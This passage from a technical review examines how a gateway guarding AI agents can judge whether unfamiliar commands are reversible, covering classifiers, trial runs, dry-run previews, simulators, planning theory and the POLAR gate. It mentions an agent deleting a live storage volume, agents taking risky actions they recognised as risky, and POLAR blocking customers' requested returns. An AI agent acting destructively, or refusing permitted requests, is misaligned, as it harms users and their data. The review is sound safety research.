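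The main test used 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. For comparison, the same language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, judged every command by itself and answered in one word. One prompt only asked it to follow standard safety guidelines, and the other listed seven kinds of danger.

| Method | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a general prompt | 63.2% | 17.0% |
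| Model with a list of dangers | 67.3% | 11.3% |
| CARE, rules only | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| CARE, with the model for borderline cases | 75.9% | 0.9% |

The rules were clearly better here, mainly because they raised few false alarms, but they still missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues calculate that if one command in a hundred were dangerous, then out of every 10,000 commands CARE would catch 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 safe ones.

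The order changed on a harder set, made up of dangerous uses of programs that the rule-writers had set aside. The published scores imply that the model with the list of dangers caught 61 of 69, while CARE caught 41. The model also stopped 16 of 69 safe commands, against CARE's 9. This gives some support to the idea that a general model handles new programs better than a list of rules does. But the programs, though new to the rules, were standard Unix tools such as `awk` and `find`, which the model would have known from its training. Neither the model nor CARE saw any documentation.

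A weakness of CARE is that it in effect treats unfamiliar programs as probably safe. Its list covers about 250 programs, and any other program gets a score of 0.35, which is given a weight of 0.3. The result, 0.105, is under the limit of 0.15, so CARE lets the command through unless something else about it looks risky. It would presumably let `storectl volume release NAME --reclaim` run.

Lowering the limit to 0.10 would stop it. In the main test, with rules only, that change raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 75.9 to 96.8 per cent, but it also raised the share of safe commands stopped from 1.8 to 23.1 per cent. Unknown programs are only some of the commands affected, since ordinary downloads also score between the two limits. The figures still give an idea of how many false alarms a gateway would raise if it stopped every command it didn't recognise, judging by the command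 alone. Reading the documentation is one way to clear some of those commands.

None of this measures reversibility. One of the safe commands in a supplementary set finds temporary files and permanently deletes them, and one of the dangerous commands gives a remote machine control of a shell, which by itself destroys nothing. A system could get every answer right in this test and still be unable to tell a permanent deletion from a temporary one.

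### Earlier command classifiers

The older classifier, developed at Huawei by Notaro and colleagues, defined its categories more closely around whether a command's effects can be reversed. It sorted commands into "safe", "risky" for those that may irreversibly alter the system, and "blocked" for those that certainly will. The researchers started from BERT, an early kind of language model, and trained it on shell scripts, then on labelled commands from Huawei's maintenance staff. They had 47,158 labelled commands and kept a tenth for testing. The classifier flagged 91.6 per cent of the risky and blocked commands, and 97.2 per cent of its flags were correct.

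Those are good results, but the labels came from an existing set of rules, which experts then corrected. A high score therefore mostly shows that the classifier learned to match Huawei's reviewed rules on the kinds of command that Huawei's staff run. It also classified each command from the command alone, with no way to look up unfamiliar programs.

*RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains shell commands to security analysts. For a company's private commands, it first retrieves the relevant passages from the company's manuals. A private command may have the same name as a public one but do something else, so the model must rely on the manual over what it learned in training. To train it to do this, the researchers replaced program names with random strings in both the commands and the manuals.

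In one test, GPT-3.5-Turbo read another model's explanation of each command and decided whether the command was malicious. It was right 81.8 per cent of the time with RACONTEUR's explanations and 70.8 per cent of the time with GPT-4's. RACONTEUR had extra training on malicious commands as well as access to manuals, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of the documentation.

### Predicting effects

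Masoudian and colleagues tested whether documentation shows that a Java method reads, writes, inserts or deletes, which is closer to the procedure above. Their system compares each description with standard definitions of the four operations using an embedding model, which converts sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then uses the operations to work out how data moves into and out of an object. It found over 82 per cent of these movements, and over 85 per cent of those it reported were correct. Language models specialised in programming found at most 75 per cent, but 94 per cent of those they reported were correct.

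Some of the language models' mistakes were elementary. One model classified `Stack.contains`, which only checks whether an object is in the stack, as a write. An earlier method by the same team, which prompted a model in two stages, classified it as a deletion. A gateway that relied on these answers would raise false alarms, which are the less harmful kind of error. On the whole, the study is good evidence that text can reveal the basic operation, at least in popular and well-documented libraries. However, it covers only effects within a running program's memory. It doesn't test effects on files or servers, messages to other people, or whether a deletion can be reversed.

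*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) includes reversibility in its risk labels. People classified 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk if the consequences were minor and reversible, or high-risk if they were serious, irreversible or likely to affect others. Language models then predicted the class from the web page and the proposed click. According to the paper's summary, even leading models got less than 60 per cent right. OpenAI's o3 identified between 26 and 51 per cent of the high-risk actions, depending on the group of websites and on whether it saw a screenshot or a text version of the page. Training a small model on the data raised its accuracy from 37 to 80 per cent, and the share of high-risk actions it identified from 20 to 76 per cent.

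Models have improved a great deal since then, so the low scores for the untrained ones are probably out of date, but one error is still instructive. Models tended to rate a "Checkout" button as high-risk because of the word on it, although clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order. The mistake with "reclaim" was the opposite, but both come from judging a verb without working out what happens next. A web page also provides less information than a manual, since a button rarely comes with a description of its effects.

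### Reversibility from documentation alone

The closest thing to a direct test is one step in a system for agents that have strayed from their task, described in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026). The system lists the changes the agent has made, fetches the documentation of the APIs involved, and has a small language model sort the changes into reversible and irreversible. Under its strict definition, a change is irreversible if the agent itself can't undo it using the information it has at that point.

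The evaluation is much weaker than the definition. A larger language model graded answers to 20 test prompts for this step from 0 to 1, and the small model's average rose only from 0.72 to 0.78 after training. Nobody compared the answers with what the APIs can actually do. El Hamraoui and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may miss undo operations that the model invented. They suggest checking in future whether the documentation mentions the operation, which amounts to asking for the supporting passage.

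No published study appears to have tested whether readers can tell from documentation alone that an unfamiliar command is reversible, by checking their judgements against what the command actually does. None seems to have compared the same model's judgements of reversibility with and without the documentation. The strong case for reading the documentation therefore rests on related tasks and on worked examples like `storectl`. Most of what a proper test needs already exists. Researchers could take commands whose effects they have observed, replace the names with random strings as Deng and colleagues did, and compare a model that has the manual with one that has only the command.

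Yao and colleagues had two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, classify 366 tools using both their descriptions and their source code. The models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89 per cent of cases. Two people then classified a sample of 60 without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56, and their judgement matched the models' label on 51 of those. The other five were false alarms, in which the models' label was "destructive" but the people considered the action reversible or harmless. The sample is small, and a reader with only the documentation would have less to go on and might err in either direction.

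An agent may also recognise an effect but fail to act on that knowledge. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. Models that weren't shown the tools' effect labels learned to associate asking with particular tool names, and asked much less often when the tools were new. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped "only a little" on unfamiliar tools.

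Any test of reversibility must also handle disagreement among the people who supply the answers. The annotators for *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which examines the effects of agents' function calls, could not agree on which functions were destructive, so a function counts as destructive if any annotator thought it was. Kovalenko and Redchych count sending an email as destructive because the recipient has read it, whereas under MCP's definition it only adds something. Two readers can therefore understand a manual equally well and still assign different classes, which is another reason to record the passage and the open questions along with the class.

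## Finding out by trial run

An agent with a disposable copy of the system can run the command there and compare the copy's state before and after. It then needs the documentation only to work out how to call the command.

### The case for observing effects

A trial run shows what the installed program does rather than what the manual's author meant it to do, so it can reveal bugs, later changes and anything the author thought too obvious to mention. If the manual says a command "reclaims" a volume, the tester can check whether the volume is still there instead of interpreting the word. A run also exposes deletions that a false description would hide, although a malicious program might behave harmlessly when it detects a test.

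Misreading how to call a command is also safer than misreading what it does. The program will usually reject a call with a wrong option, and the agent can try again. But if the agent misjudges the effect of a valid call, there is no error message, and the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody needs the data.

### How Caruca learns what `rm` does

*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) describes a system that works out what shell commands do by running them. The system supplies specifications to programs that speed up shell scripts or search them for bugs. These programs need a specification for every command in a script, and until now researchers have written those specifications by hand.

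Caruca begins by using a language model, GPT-4o, to turn the command's manual page or help text into a syntax specification. This is the only step that uses the model. The specification lists the command's flags, its options that take a value, and its other arguments, each with a type such as "path" or "integer". For `rm`, it marks `-r` and `-f` as flags and whatever follows them as paths. If the specification is badly formed, Caruca sends the error back to the model, giving up after three failed attempts.

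Caruca then combines the flags and fills in sample arguments to generate invocations, or specific calls to the command. It pairs each invocation with several file-system states, because the same call can have different effects in different states. Plain `rm` deletes a file but fails if the path leads to a directory or to nothing. With `-r` it also deletes directories and everything in them, and with `-f` it ignores missing files. Caruca therefore tries paths that lead to a file, an empty directory, a non-empty directory, or nothing. For `rm` this produces 8,749,056 combinations, even though Caruca uses at most four flags or options at a time.

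Each combination runs in its own sandbox. The command can read the machine's files, but its changes go to a separate layer, which Caruca compares with the original and then discards. A tracer also records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to read, write or delete something. When `rm` runs on an ordinary file, the simplified trace shows it reading the path and then deleting it.

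Finally, fixed rules turn the traces into conditions that hold before and after the command. If `rm` is run without flags on a path that leads to a file, nothing exists at that path afterwards and the command reports success. With `-r` and `-f` together, the outcome is the same whether the path led to a file, a directory or nothing. A gateway could use these conditions to determine that `rm -rf` removes whatever is at the path, without interpreting the word "force".

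### How well Caruca did

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's specifications with hand-written ones for 60 commands and found Caruca's correct for 59. The exception was `git`, which needs a folder that already contains a Git repository, and Caruca's sample file systems don't include one. Some of the hand-written specifications were wrong outside the cases their authors had tested. According to one, `grep` always handles each line independently, but that isn't true of `grep -c`, which counts matching lines.

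Caruca's correct results cover less than a gateway would need, because most of the hand-written specifications concern whether a command can be split up to run faster. Only 18 describe the state of the files before and after the command runs, although Caruca got all 18 right.

The model read 99.7 per cent of flags, options and arguments correctly across 120 commands, and made no mistakes on 116 of them. Lamprou and colleagues describe the remaining mistakes as non-catastrophic, which is fair if the aim is to speed up scripts. But most of them were omissions, and Caruca never tests an option that the model has left out. The model missed an option in `sort` that lets the user name another program for `sort` to run, and a gateway should account for options like that.

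With at most two flags or options at a time, Caruca finishes 103 of the 120 commands within an hour and all but one within a day. With up to four, it finishes 80 within an hour, and 24 take more than a day. Times over five hours are projections, because the researchers stopped each command at that point. The slowest is `convert`, an image converter, at a projected 99 hours even with the two-option limit. It has many options that hardly change what it does to files.

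An agent in the middle of a task can't wait a day, but someone can run Caruca in advance and store the specification, or have it test a single invocation.

### Reading syntax and reading effects

Lamprou and colleagues limit the model to syntax because the structure of a command's arguments is "typically unambiguous", unlike usage examples and descriptions of behaviour. This is plausible, since a flag either takes a value or doesn't, whereas a description like "return the space to the pool" can be read in several ways.

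But they didn't test whether GPT-4o could predict each command's effects from the manual, which they could have done by comparing its predictions with the traces. So the results show that observation works, but not that reading the manual fails. Memory may also have raised the syntax score, since many of the 120 commands are among the best-known programs in computing.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, come closer to a direct comparison. They built working imitations of tools that people use through personal accounts, such as those of Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service. They based one set on documentation alone and another on records of real calls, including calls designed to fail. They tested both sets on 50 real calls to 14 Lark tools, and half of those calls had succeeded. The imitations built from documentation matched the real outcome, success or failure,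 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for those built from real calls.

Guessing would have been right about half the time, so documentation alone was barely useful here. The imitations built from it rejected 13 of the 25 calls that had really worked, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to restrictions the imitations had invented. This is strong evidence that documentation is a poor guide to how a service responds, but weaker evidence about effects, because a reader may know that a tool deletes a message without knowing which badly formed requests it will reject.

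### Previews

Many programs offer an easier trial, a preview option often called `--dry-run`. Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems to match a configuration file, can print a plan of everything it would create, change or destroy. The plan may show that a small edit to the file would make Terraform delete a database and create an empty one in its place. A reader could not learn of that deletion from any manual, because it depends on the file and on what already exists.

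PowerShell's preview option is `-WhatIf`. Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, a guide on Microsoft's documentation site, shows it added to a command that deletes everything in a folder. PowerShell prints one line for each of the three files that would be deleted. An agent that had misjudged which files the command covered would find out before deleting them.

Previews differ in how much of the real operation they carry out. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, originally did its dry runs entirely on the user's computer, which skipped the server's checks. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) introduces a fuller version that runs on the server. The server fills in default values, checks the request and passes it through admission controllers, components that can reject or alter it. It then returns the resulting object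 without storing it.

Even a server-side dry run shows only how the stored configuration would change. According to the documentation for Knative, a system for running web services on Kubernetes, such a dry run starts no programs and contacts no outside systems. The agent still has to work out how the running system would respond to the change.

### Previews that make real changes

An agent usually learns about a preview option from the documentation, but the option works only if the program's author has written code to prevent every change. A command run in preview mode can therefore still change something, even if the documentation says it won't.

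A PowerShell function accepts `-WhatIf` once its author adds a line declaring support for previews. The author should also put each change behind a call to `ShouldProcess`, which returns "false" during a preview. *Implementing ShouldProcess For Your Functions* (2018) gives an example, `Remove-Thing`, that declares support but makes its change without checking. A missing check isn't always a mistake, because the declaration can be enough if a function mainly calls other commands that do check. Someone who sees only the list of options can't tell which case applies.

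A preview can fail even when every author has been careful. A function normally passes the `-WhatIf` setting to the commands it calls, but Marquette explains that this doesn't happen when a function in one script module (a package of PowerShell code) calls a function in another. Two modules that each preview correctly can therefore make real changes when one uses the other. Marquette considers this very dangerous and advises users to test such combinations or assume they don't work.

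Kubernetes guards against a similar problem. According to *KEP-576*, the design document for its dry-run feature, admission controllers may make changes of their own as long as something cleans up after failed requests. The server therefore refuses a dry run unless every admission controller involved has declared that it has no side effects during one. Refusing by default is sensible, but the declaration, like any other label, may be wrong.

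An agent can reduce the risk by trying the preview in a sandbox, or by running it with read-only credentials if it works with them.

### Having a model imagine the result

If there is no copy of the system and no preview, a language model can simulate it. In ToolEmu, an early attempt from 2023, a model makes up the result of each tool call, so researchers can put an agent in a dangerous situation without building the tools or risking any damage. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios drawn from ToolEmu's 144 test cases, which involve 311 tools. It reports that models recognised over 98 per cent of risky actions described in general terms, but usually took a risky action themselves when placed in the same situation.

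ToolEmu was meant for testing agents, and simulated results can be good enough for that, but they are still unreliable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives a false positive rate of 31.2 per cent, so about three in ten of the failures ToolEmu reported were not genuine.

When a model judges an unfamiliar command by predicting its result, it is still interpreting the documentation, because it has only the description and its general knowledge. If it misreads `--reclaim` as a simple disconnection, it will wrongly predict that the volume survives.

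The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what a terminal, website or other system will return. Another model compares each prediction with the real output and scores it on five criteria. On terminal commands, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, 59 out of 100, and the larger Qwen model scored 58. The predictions are far from reliable, although these scores are not percentages of correct predictions. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five criteria overall.

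Predicting the output correctly would still not be enough. Deleting a file may print nothing, and the effect shows only when something tries to read the file later, as Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*. They tested simulators on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In a world simulated by an ordinary prompted model, an agent completed 97 per cent of its tasks, but when the researchers repeated the same actions in the real game, only 3 per cent succeeded. In one case the model had accepted a `put` command that the game doesn't support, and its later responses were consistent with that mistake.

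The paper's own simulator did much better: 85 per cent of tasks succeeded on replay, compared with 93 per cent when the agent played the real game from the start. The simulator could look up recorded play and kept a separate record of the current state of the world.

OpenAI's researchers also made their simulations more realistic by giving the model more real information. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulated tool results for coding agents and had another model try to tell the real session from a simulated one. At first, the simulated session passed as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulator could see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code, look up past tool responses and read from live services. The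 test measured whether the results looked real, not whether they were correct.

### What a trial cannot reach

The most obvious objection to a trial run is that an agent can't copy a bank or a hosting provider, and can't unsend an email. It also can't experiment safely on the live systems. Williams and colleagues note that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict.

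One option is to try the command on a substitute for the real service. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, provides local versions of mail, web and business services. But a substitute reproduces only the behavior its builders knew about. Builders who had read only Railway's API page, for example, would probably have written a version of `volumeDelete` that didn't delete the backups.

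Test accounts on the real service are better, and Wang and colleagues used them to collect records of real calls. Someone unsure about `volumeDelete` could have created a small volume on Railway, backed it up, deleted it through the API and checked whether the backup was still there. The test would have shown that the backup disappeared from the customer's view, but not that Railway had disaster backups or that the PocketOS agent was about to delete a live volume.

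Another objection is that the first call may do the harm. A sandbox prevents this only if it isolates everything the command can reach. Caruca isolates files, users and processes but not the network, so a command might make real changes on a remote server during the test. Where no adequate sandbox exists, saving the current state before a real call gives some protection.

Trials also leave some conditions untested. Lamprou and colleagues found that 99.998 per cent of the commands in 49,000 shell scripts from GitHub used no more than four flags or options. That is a good reason to stop at four when describing common programs, but a rare combination may be the harmful one, and an unfamiliar command may not appear in those scripts at all. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from its surroundings that can change what it does.

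This objection matters less to an agent than to someone trying to describe a whole command. The agent plans to run one invocation and can test exactly that, with its own environment variables set. But the test system still differs from the real one.

A trace shows what a command changed, but not whether anyone can undo the change. The trace of `rm` is the same whether or not a copy of the file exists elsewhere. To find out, the agent has to run the supposed undo command as well and compare the result with the original state.

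### Trying out `storectl`

Caruca's sandbox would not be enough for `storectl`. The sandbox redirects changes to ordinary files, whereas `storectl` sends requests to a storage system, which acts on volumes. The agent needs a small disposable storage system with one host and a test volume that has known contents and a few snapshots. From the help text, it needs only the two options and the position of the volume name, which give the same four forms as before.

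The agent should run the previews first. Comparing the system before and after confirms that `--dry-run` changes nothing, with or without `--reclaim`, which settles two questions the documentation left open. The printed plan may be less useful. If it only repeats that the space will return to the pool, the agent still won't know what happens to the snapshots.

Running `release --reclaim` answers that within minutes. The volume and its snapshots disappear from the system's listing, and `attach` fails.

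Plain `release` is more likely to mislead the agent. On an idle test host, `attach` brings the volume back with identical contents, so the agent concludes that `release` is reversible. Data is lost only if a program is still writing when `release` runs. A generator that varies only arguments and files, as Caruca's does, would miss this condition, just as Caruca failed on `git` because its designers had not included the necessary condition.

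Reading the help carefully is still useful here, because it left an open question about programs that are using the volume. A tester who followed that up would start a program that writes continuously, run `release` and then `attach`, and find the most recent writes missing.

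## Requiring a known way back

The tester found the missing writes only by running the supposed undo command, `attach`. A gateway can count an action as reversible only if someone can name, before it runs, the steps that would restore the earlier state. If nobody can, the gateway treats the action as irreversible, however harmless the help text sounds.

The main argument for the rule is that people can check a list of recovery steps, whereas the absence of a warning proves little. They can check, for example, whether the agent has permission to run the restore command. If someone had needed to list the steps before the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, the obvious answer would have been to restore the latest backup. Checking that answer would have led them to the warning on Railway's page about backups.

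A false recovery path is also easier to expose than a false label, because anyone can try the recovery command, such as `undelete`, on a test file. If the action turns out to be a mistake, the agent already has instructions for repairing it.

### Reversible in one state or in every state

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, has exact definitions of reversibility. A state is a set of facts. Each action is defined by the facts that must hold before it can run (its preconditions), the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. All other facts stay the same. If *a*[*s*] is the state that results from running action *a* in state *s*, then *a* is reversible in *s* when some sequence of actions leads from *a*[*s*] back to *s*.

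The sequence may be different for each starting state. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a stricter property, uniform reversibility. It requires a single sequence, called a reverse plan, to work for every state under consideration. If those states include every state in which the action can run, the action is universally and uniformly reversible. This is roughly what people mean when they call one command the undo of another.

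*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives the example of a truck on one-way roads from A to B, B to C and C to A. After driving from A to B, the truck can return to A through C. This works wherever the packages are and whatever else is true, so the drive is universally and uniformly reversible. If the road from C to A closes, the drive becomes irreversible.

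Now suppose a truck can enter a town only if the town has a free space. The return journey needs a space at C, though the original drive did not. If another truck has taken that space, the reverse plan fails. The drive from A to B is still uniformly reversible, but only over the states in which C has a free space.

Chrpa and colleagues prove a general version of this. A single reverse plan can work from every starting state only if its steps involve only facts mentioned in the original action's preconditions. If a step requires some other fact, the plan fails in states where that fact is false. If a step changes some other fact, two starting states that differ only in that fact end up identical, so the plan fails to restore at least one of them. So if the manual page for an undo command lists a requirement that the original command doesn't have, there are probably situations in which the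 undo won't work.

Real commands take arguments, and *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) extends the definitions to cover them. Unloading a package undoes loading it for any package, truck and location, so this has to be established only once. The paper also shows that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a command is reversible if the condition on the starting states can be any formula of first-order logic. An algorithm does exist for universal and uniform reversibility, but in the worst case the problem is as hard as planning itself.

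### Why "create" does not undo "delete"

Suppose a file contains either "paid" or "unpaid". The delete command requires only that the file exists, and it removes both the file and its text. Running "create" afterwards produces an empty file with the same name. No fixed sequence of commands can restore the text in both cases, because the system is in the same state after the deletion whichever word the file contained. Any sequence that restores "paid" will also write "paid" when the file had contained "unpaid".

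*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues) uses the term "overwritten variables" for facts, like the file's text, that an action changes when its preconditions don't specify their earlier values. These are often the facts that an undo command can't restore.

The basic definition of reversibility requires only that some sequence of actions would restore the earlier state. By that definition, deleting a file is always reversible, because someone could recreate it and type the same text, even if nobody remembers what the text was. That is too weak a requirement for an agent, which has to know which sequence to use. If the agent copies the file before deleting it, copying it back restores the file whatever it contained.

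Commands that look like opposites can fail to undo each other. Daum and colleagues tested a standard planning problem in which a satellite's instruments can be switched off and on. Switching an instrument on again wipes its calibration, so the undo has to include turning the satellite towards a calibration target, by a route that depends on where it was pointing. Their program found a plan with 20 ordinary actions and six observations, with branches for the different cases.

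*Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to undo operations on Amazon's cloud platform. An administrator records a checkpoint, and if something goes wrong, a planning program searches for a sequence of API calls that leads back to it. But starting a virtual machine doesn't fully reverse stopping it, because the machine may come back with a different network address. A resource that has to be created again gets a new identifier and creation time.

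Weber and colleagues deal with this in two ways. Administrators list the properties that must be restored and ignore the rest, since a changed creation time rarely matters. The system also replaces each deletion with a "pseudo-delete", which is reversible only because the real deletion waits until the administrator commits the changes. With these adjustments, the program checked 35 operations in 11 seconds by solving 1,330 small planning problems.

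The accuracy of the verdicts depends on the accuracy of the model of the operations. Daum and colleagues re-examined the model from this project and found that one version lacked some preconditions. For example, a stopped machine never has a reserved address, but the model didn't include this. The original checker therefore considered situations that can't occur and wrongly classified starting a machine as impossible to undo. If a model omits an effect instead of a precondition, the checker is more likely to make the opposite error and classify an irreversible operation as reversible.

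Daum and colleagues also offer a weaker requirement that may suit administrators better. An action is "rectifiable" if everything that was true before can be made true again, even if something new is left over. Creating an autoscaling group, which adds and removes machines as demand changes, can't be undone exactly in their model, but it is rectifiable. The weaker requirement is safe only if what is left over does no harm. A stray log entry is probably harmless, but a public copy of a confidential file is not.

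### Learning from experience what can be undone

Planning requires someone to write down what every action does. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns from rewards by trial and error, and several researchers have used this experience to estimate whether an action can be undone.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies, or rules for choosing actions, at the same time. The task policy is trained to do the job, and the reset policy is trained to return everything to the starting position. Training the reset policy also produces a value for each action in each state, which in the simplest case is the probability of getting back to the start after that action. If the task policy proposes an action whose value is too low, the system cancels the action and switches to the reset policy.

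In a small grid world, raising the minimum value from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 per cent, and the agent took no longer to solve the task. In a simulation of a robot pushing a puck, the system eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. All of these experiments were simulations.

The system classifies a state as irreversible after the reset policy has failed a set number of times, even though another policy might find a way back. This caution suits a gateway, since an agent can't use a way back that it can't find. The learning process is more of a problem because, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. They also count every manual reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

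In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed estimating reversibility from the order in which an agent sees states. A broken glass comes after a whole one but never before it, so breaking a glass probably can't be reversed. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, so opening a door is probably reversible. Nobody has to label the states, because recordings of the agent's experience already contain the order.

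*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes a method for scoring whether an action can be reversed. The method collects pairs of states that occur within a limited time of each other and trains a classifier to predict which came first. If the state after an action almost always occurs later than the state before it, the score is close to 1 and the action is probably irreversible. A score near 0.5 means that neither order is more common, which suggests that the action is reversible.

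The order depends on the agent's habits as well as on what is possible. If an agent always opens a door and never closes it, opening the door will look irreversible. Sorstkins and colleagues add that irreversible changes can also be classified as reversible. The method misses any return that takes longer than its time limit, and it applies one threshold to every kind of action. It also cannot undo an action the agent has already taken.

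Rollback-augmented learning uses counts rather than a trained classifier. After each action, it checks whether the agent returns to the earlier state within a fixed number of steps, and it keeps a running average for each combination of state and action. It penalizes actions with a low average. If an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, the system puts the agent back where it was.

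Sorstkins and colleagues tested this in two small standard environments. In CliffWalking, where the agent must cross a grid beside a cliff, it reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent and raised the average reward by 55 per cent. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9 per cent and raised the reward by 65.7 per cent. Further tests showed that the rollback accounted for most of the improvement.

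But the rollback resets the simulator to its previous state, which is always possible in a simulator. The results show how useful an undo is to an agent that already has one, but they are little help in deciding whether Railway will restore a deleted volume.

All of these methods need experience with the command, and an agent has none when the command is unfamiliar. It could get some by running the command on a disposable copy of the system, but that would be a trial run. A hosting provider might be able to learn from its logs, for example by counting how often customers reattach a volume after releasing it, but by then the command would be unfamiliar only to the agent.

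### POLAR's hand-written relations

*POLAR* replaces experience with relations that a human curator writes for each tool that changes something. These relations fall into five tiers, each with its own rule for scoring how well the agent can recover.

| Tier | What the curator records | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | another tool exactly reverses this one | the curator's confidence | loading and unloading the same package |
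| 2 | the tool can reverse its own effect while a stated condition holds | the confidence if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | changing the bags on a flight reservation |
| 3 | another action makes up for this one at a named cost | confidence × (1 − loss) | changing flights and paying the price difference |
| 4 | the tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | spending a single-use travel certificate |
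| 5 | the effect goes outside the system | 0 | emailing a certificate |

The confidence and the loss are numbers between 0 and 1. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, a tier 3 step scores 0.855. Cancelling a flight belongs in tier 3 rather than tier 1 because rebooking creates a new reservation number.

When an agent proposes a change, POLAR works backwards from the last step and looks for a relation that would undo each step. It checks any conditions against a record of the current state, which it rebuilds from the database and the agent's earlier calls. If it finds a complete recovery sequence, it gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. Three steps with scores of 0.99, 0.855 and 0 therefore score 0 together. An average would be misleading because two good steps don't make up for an impossible one.

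POLAR refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. It records which step was the problem, so a curator who disagrees can go straight to the relation responsible. POLAR doesn't run the recovery sequence or simulate the state after the call. The paper describes the sequence as a hypothesis, not as proof that recovery will work.

The researchers tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent must handle a request correctly. They used six models in three domains (airline, retail and telecom) and attempted 150 runs for each combination. The table shows the change in mean reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) compared with the same model without a gate, rounded to two decimal places.

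| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Nemotron Nano 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Retail | +0.03 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Telecom | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

The mean reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, four of which were the weaker models in the airline domain. In retail it fell for five of the six models, and the two models that did best without a gate in the airline and retail domains lost the most there. Errors cut short many Llama and Gemini runs, including more than half of Gemini's retail runs, so those figures are less reliable.

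The losses in retail probably come from blocking actions that customers had asked for. POLAR classes returns and exchanges of delivered goods as external effects, and it blocked the tools for these most often. With GPT-OSS 120B, it blocked the return tool 150 times. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes usually wants exactly that, whether or not the shop can reverse the return.

The airline gains are not clear evidence for the method either. In another test with Qwen3 8B, the researchers switched off every tier except the first. The airline domain has no tier 1 relations, so POLAR then refused almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests, so searching for a way back had no measurable benefit over refusing almost every change. Perhaps this weak model made so many wrong changes that stopping nearly all of them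 helped.

The choice of threshold also strongly affects the result. The researchers examined 996 decisions for which POLAR had found at least one candidate recovery. In the airline domain, all of these had a candidate that met a threshold of 0.50, 36.6 per cent had one that met 0.80, and 17.6 per cent had one that met 0.85. Many of the cases therefore depend on the curator's estimates of confidence and loss, which nobody has checked against actual recoveries.

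The experiment didn't measure safety directly. The reward shows whether the agent handled the request correctly, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. A gate could prevent a disaster and still lower the reward, or raise the reward without preventing any harm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the principle of requiring a way back, but better evidence that a gateway shouldn't refuse every action that lacks one, especially when the user asked for the action. POLAR has a setting that asks the user to confirm instead of refusing, but its records were too incomplete for the researchers to report how well it worked.

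### `release` and `attach` as a candidate pair

Writing relations by hand is slow, and an agent with a new command can't wait for a curator to start from nothing. The relations that POLAR's model drafts from a tool's documentation could give the curator a starting point, but the gate doesn't use them until a curator approves them. This seems a sensible use of documentation, which is a good source of candidate pairs of commands but much weaker as proof that the pairs work.

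For `storectl`, the help text suggests this pair:

```
release   before: volume on host     after: volume free
attach    before: volume free        after: volume on host
```

In this small model, `attach` completely undoes `release`. Both commands involve only the connection between the volume and the host, so `release` is universally and uniformly reversible by Chrpa and colleagues' test. A curator who trusted the help text might confidently put the pair in tier 1.

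The model is wrong because it omits the host's cache, and the preconditions of `release` don't require that cache to be empty. The waiting writes are an overwritten variable, like the text of the deleted file. If the agent adds the condition that no writes are waiting, the pair works again, just as the truck's return journey works when there is a space at C.

The help text leaves at least four conditions unproved.

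| Condition for getting back | How the agent could settle it |
|---|---|
| No writes are waiting in the cache | inspect the host just before the release |
| `attach` restores the connection with its old settings | run both commands on a test volume |
| The agent has permission to run `attach` | check its credentials |
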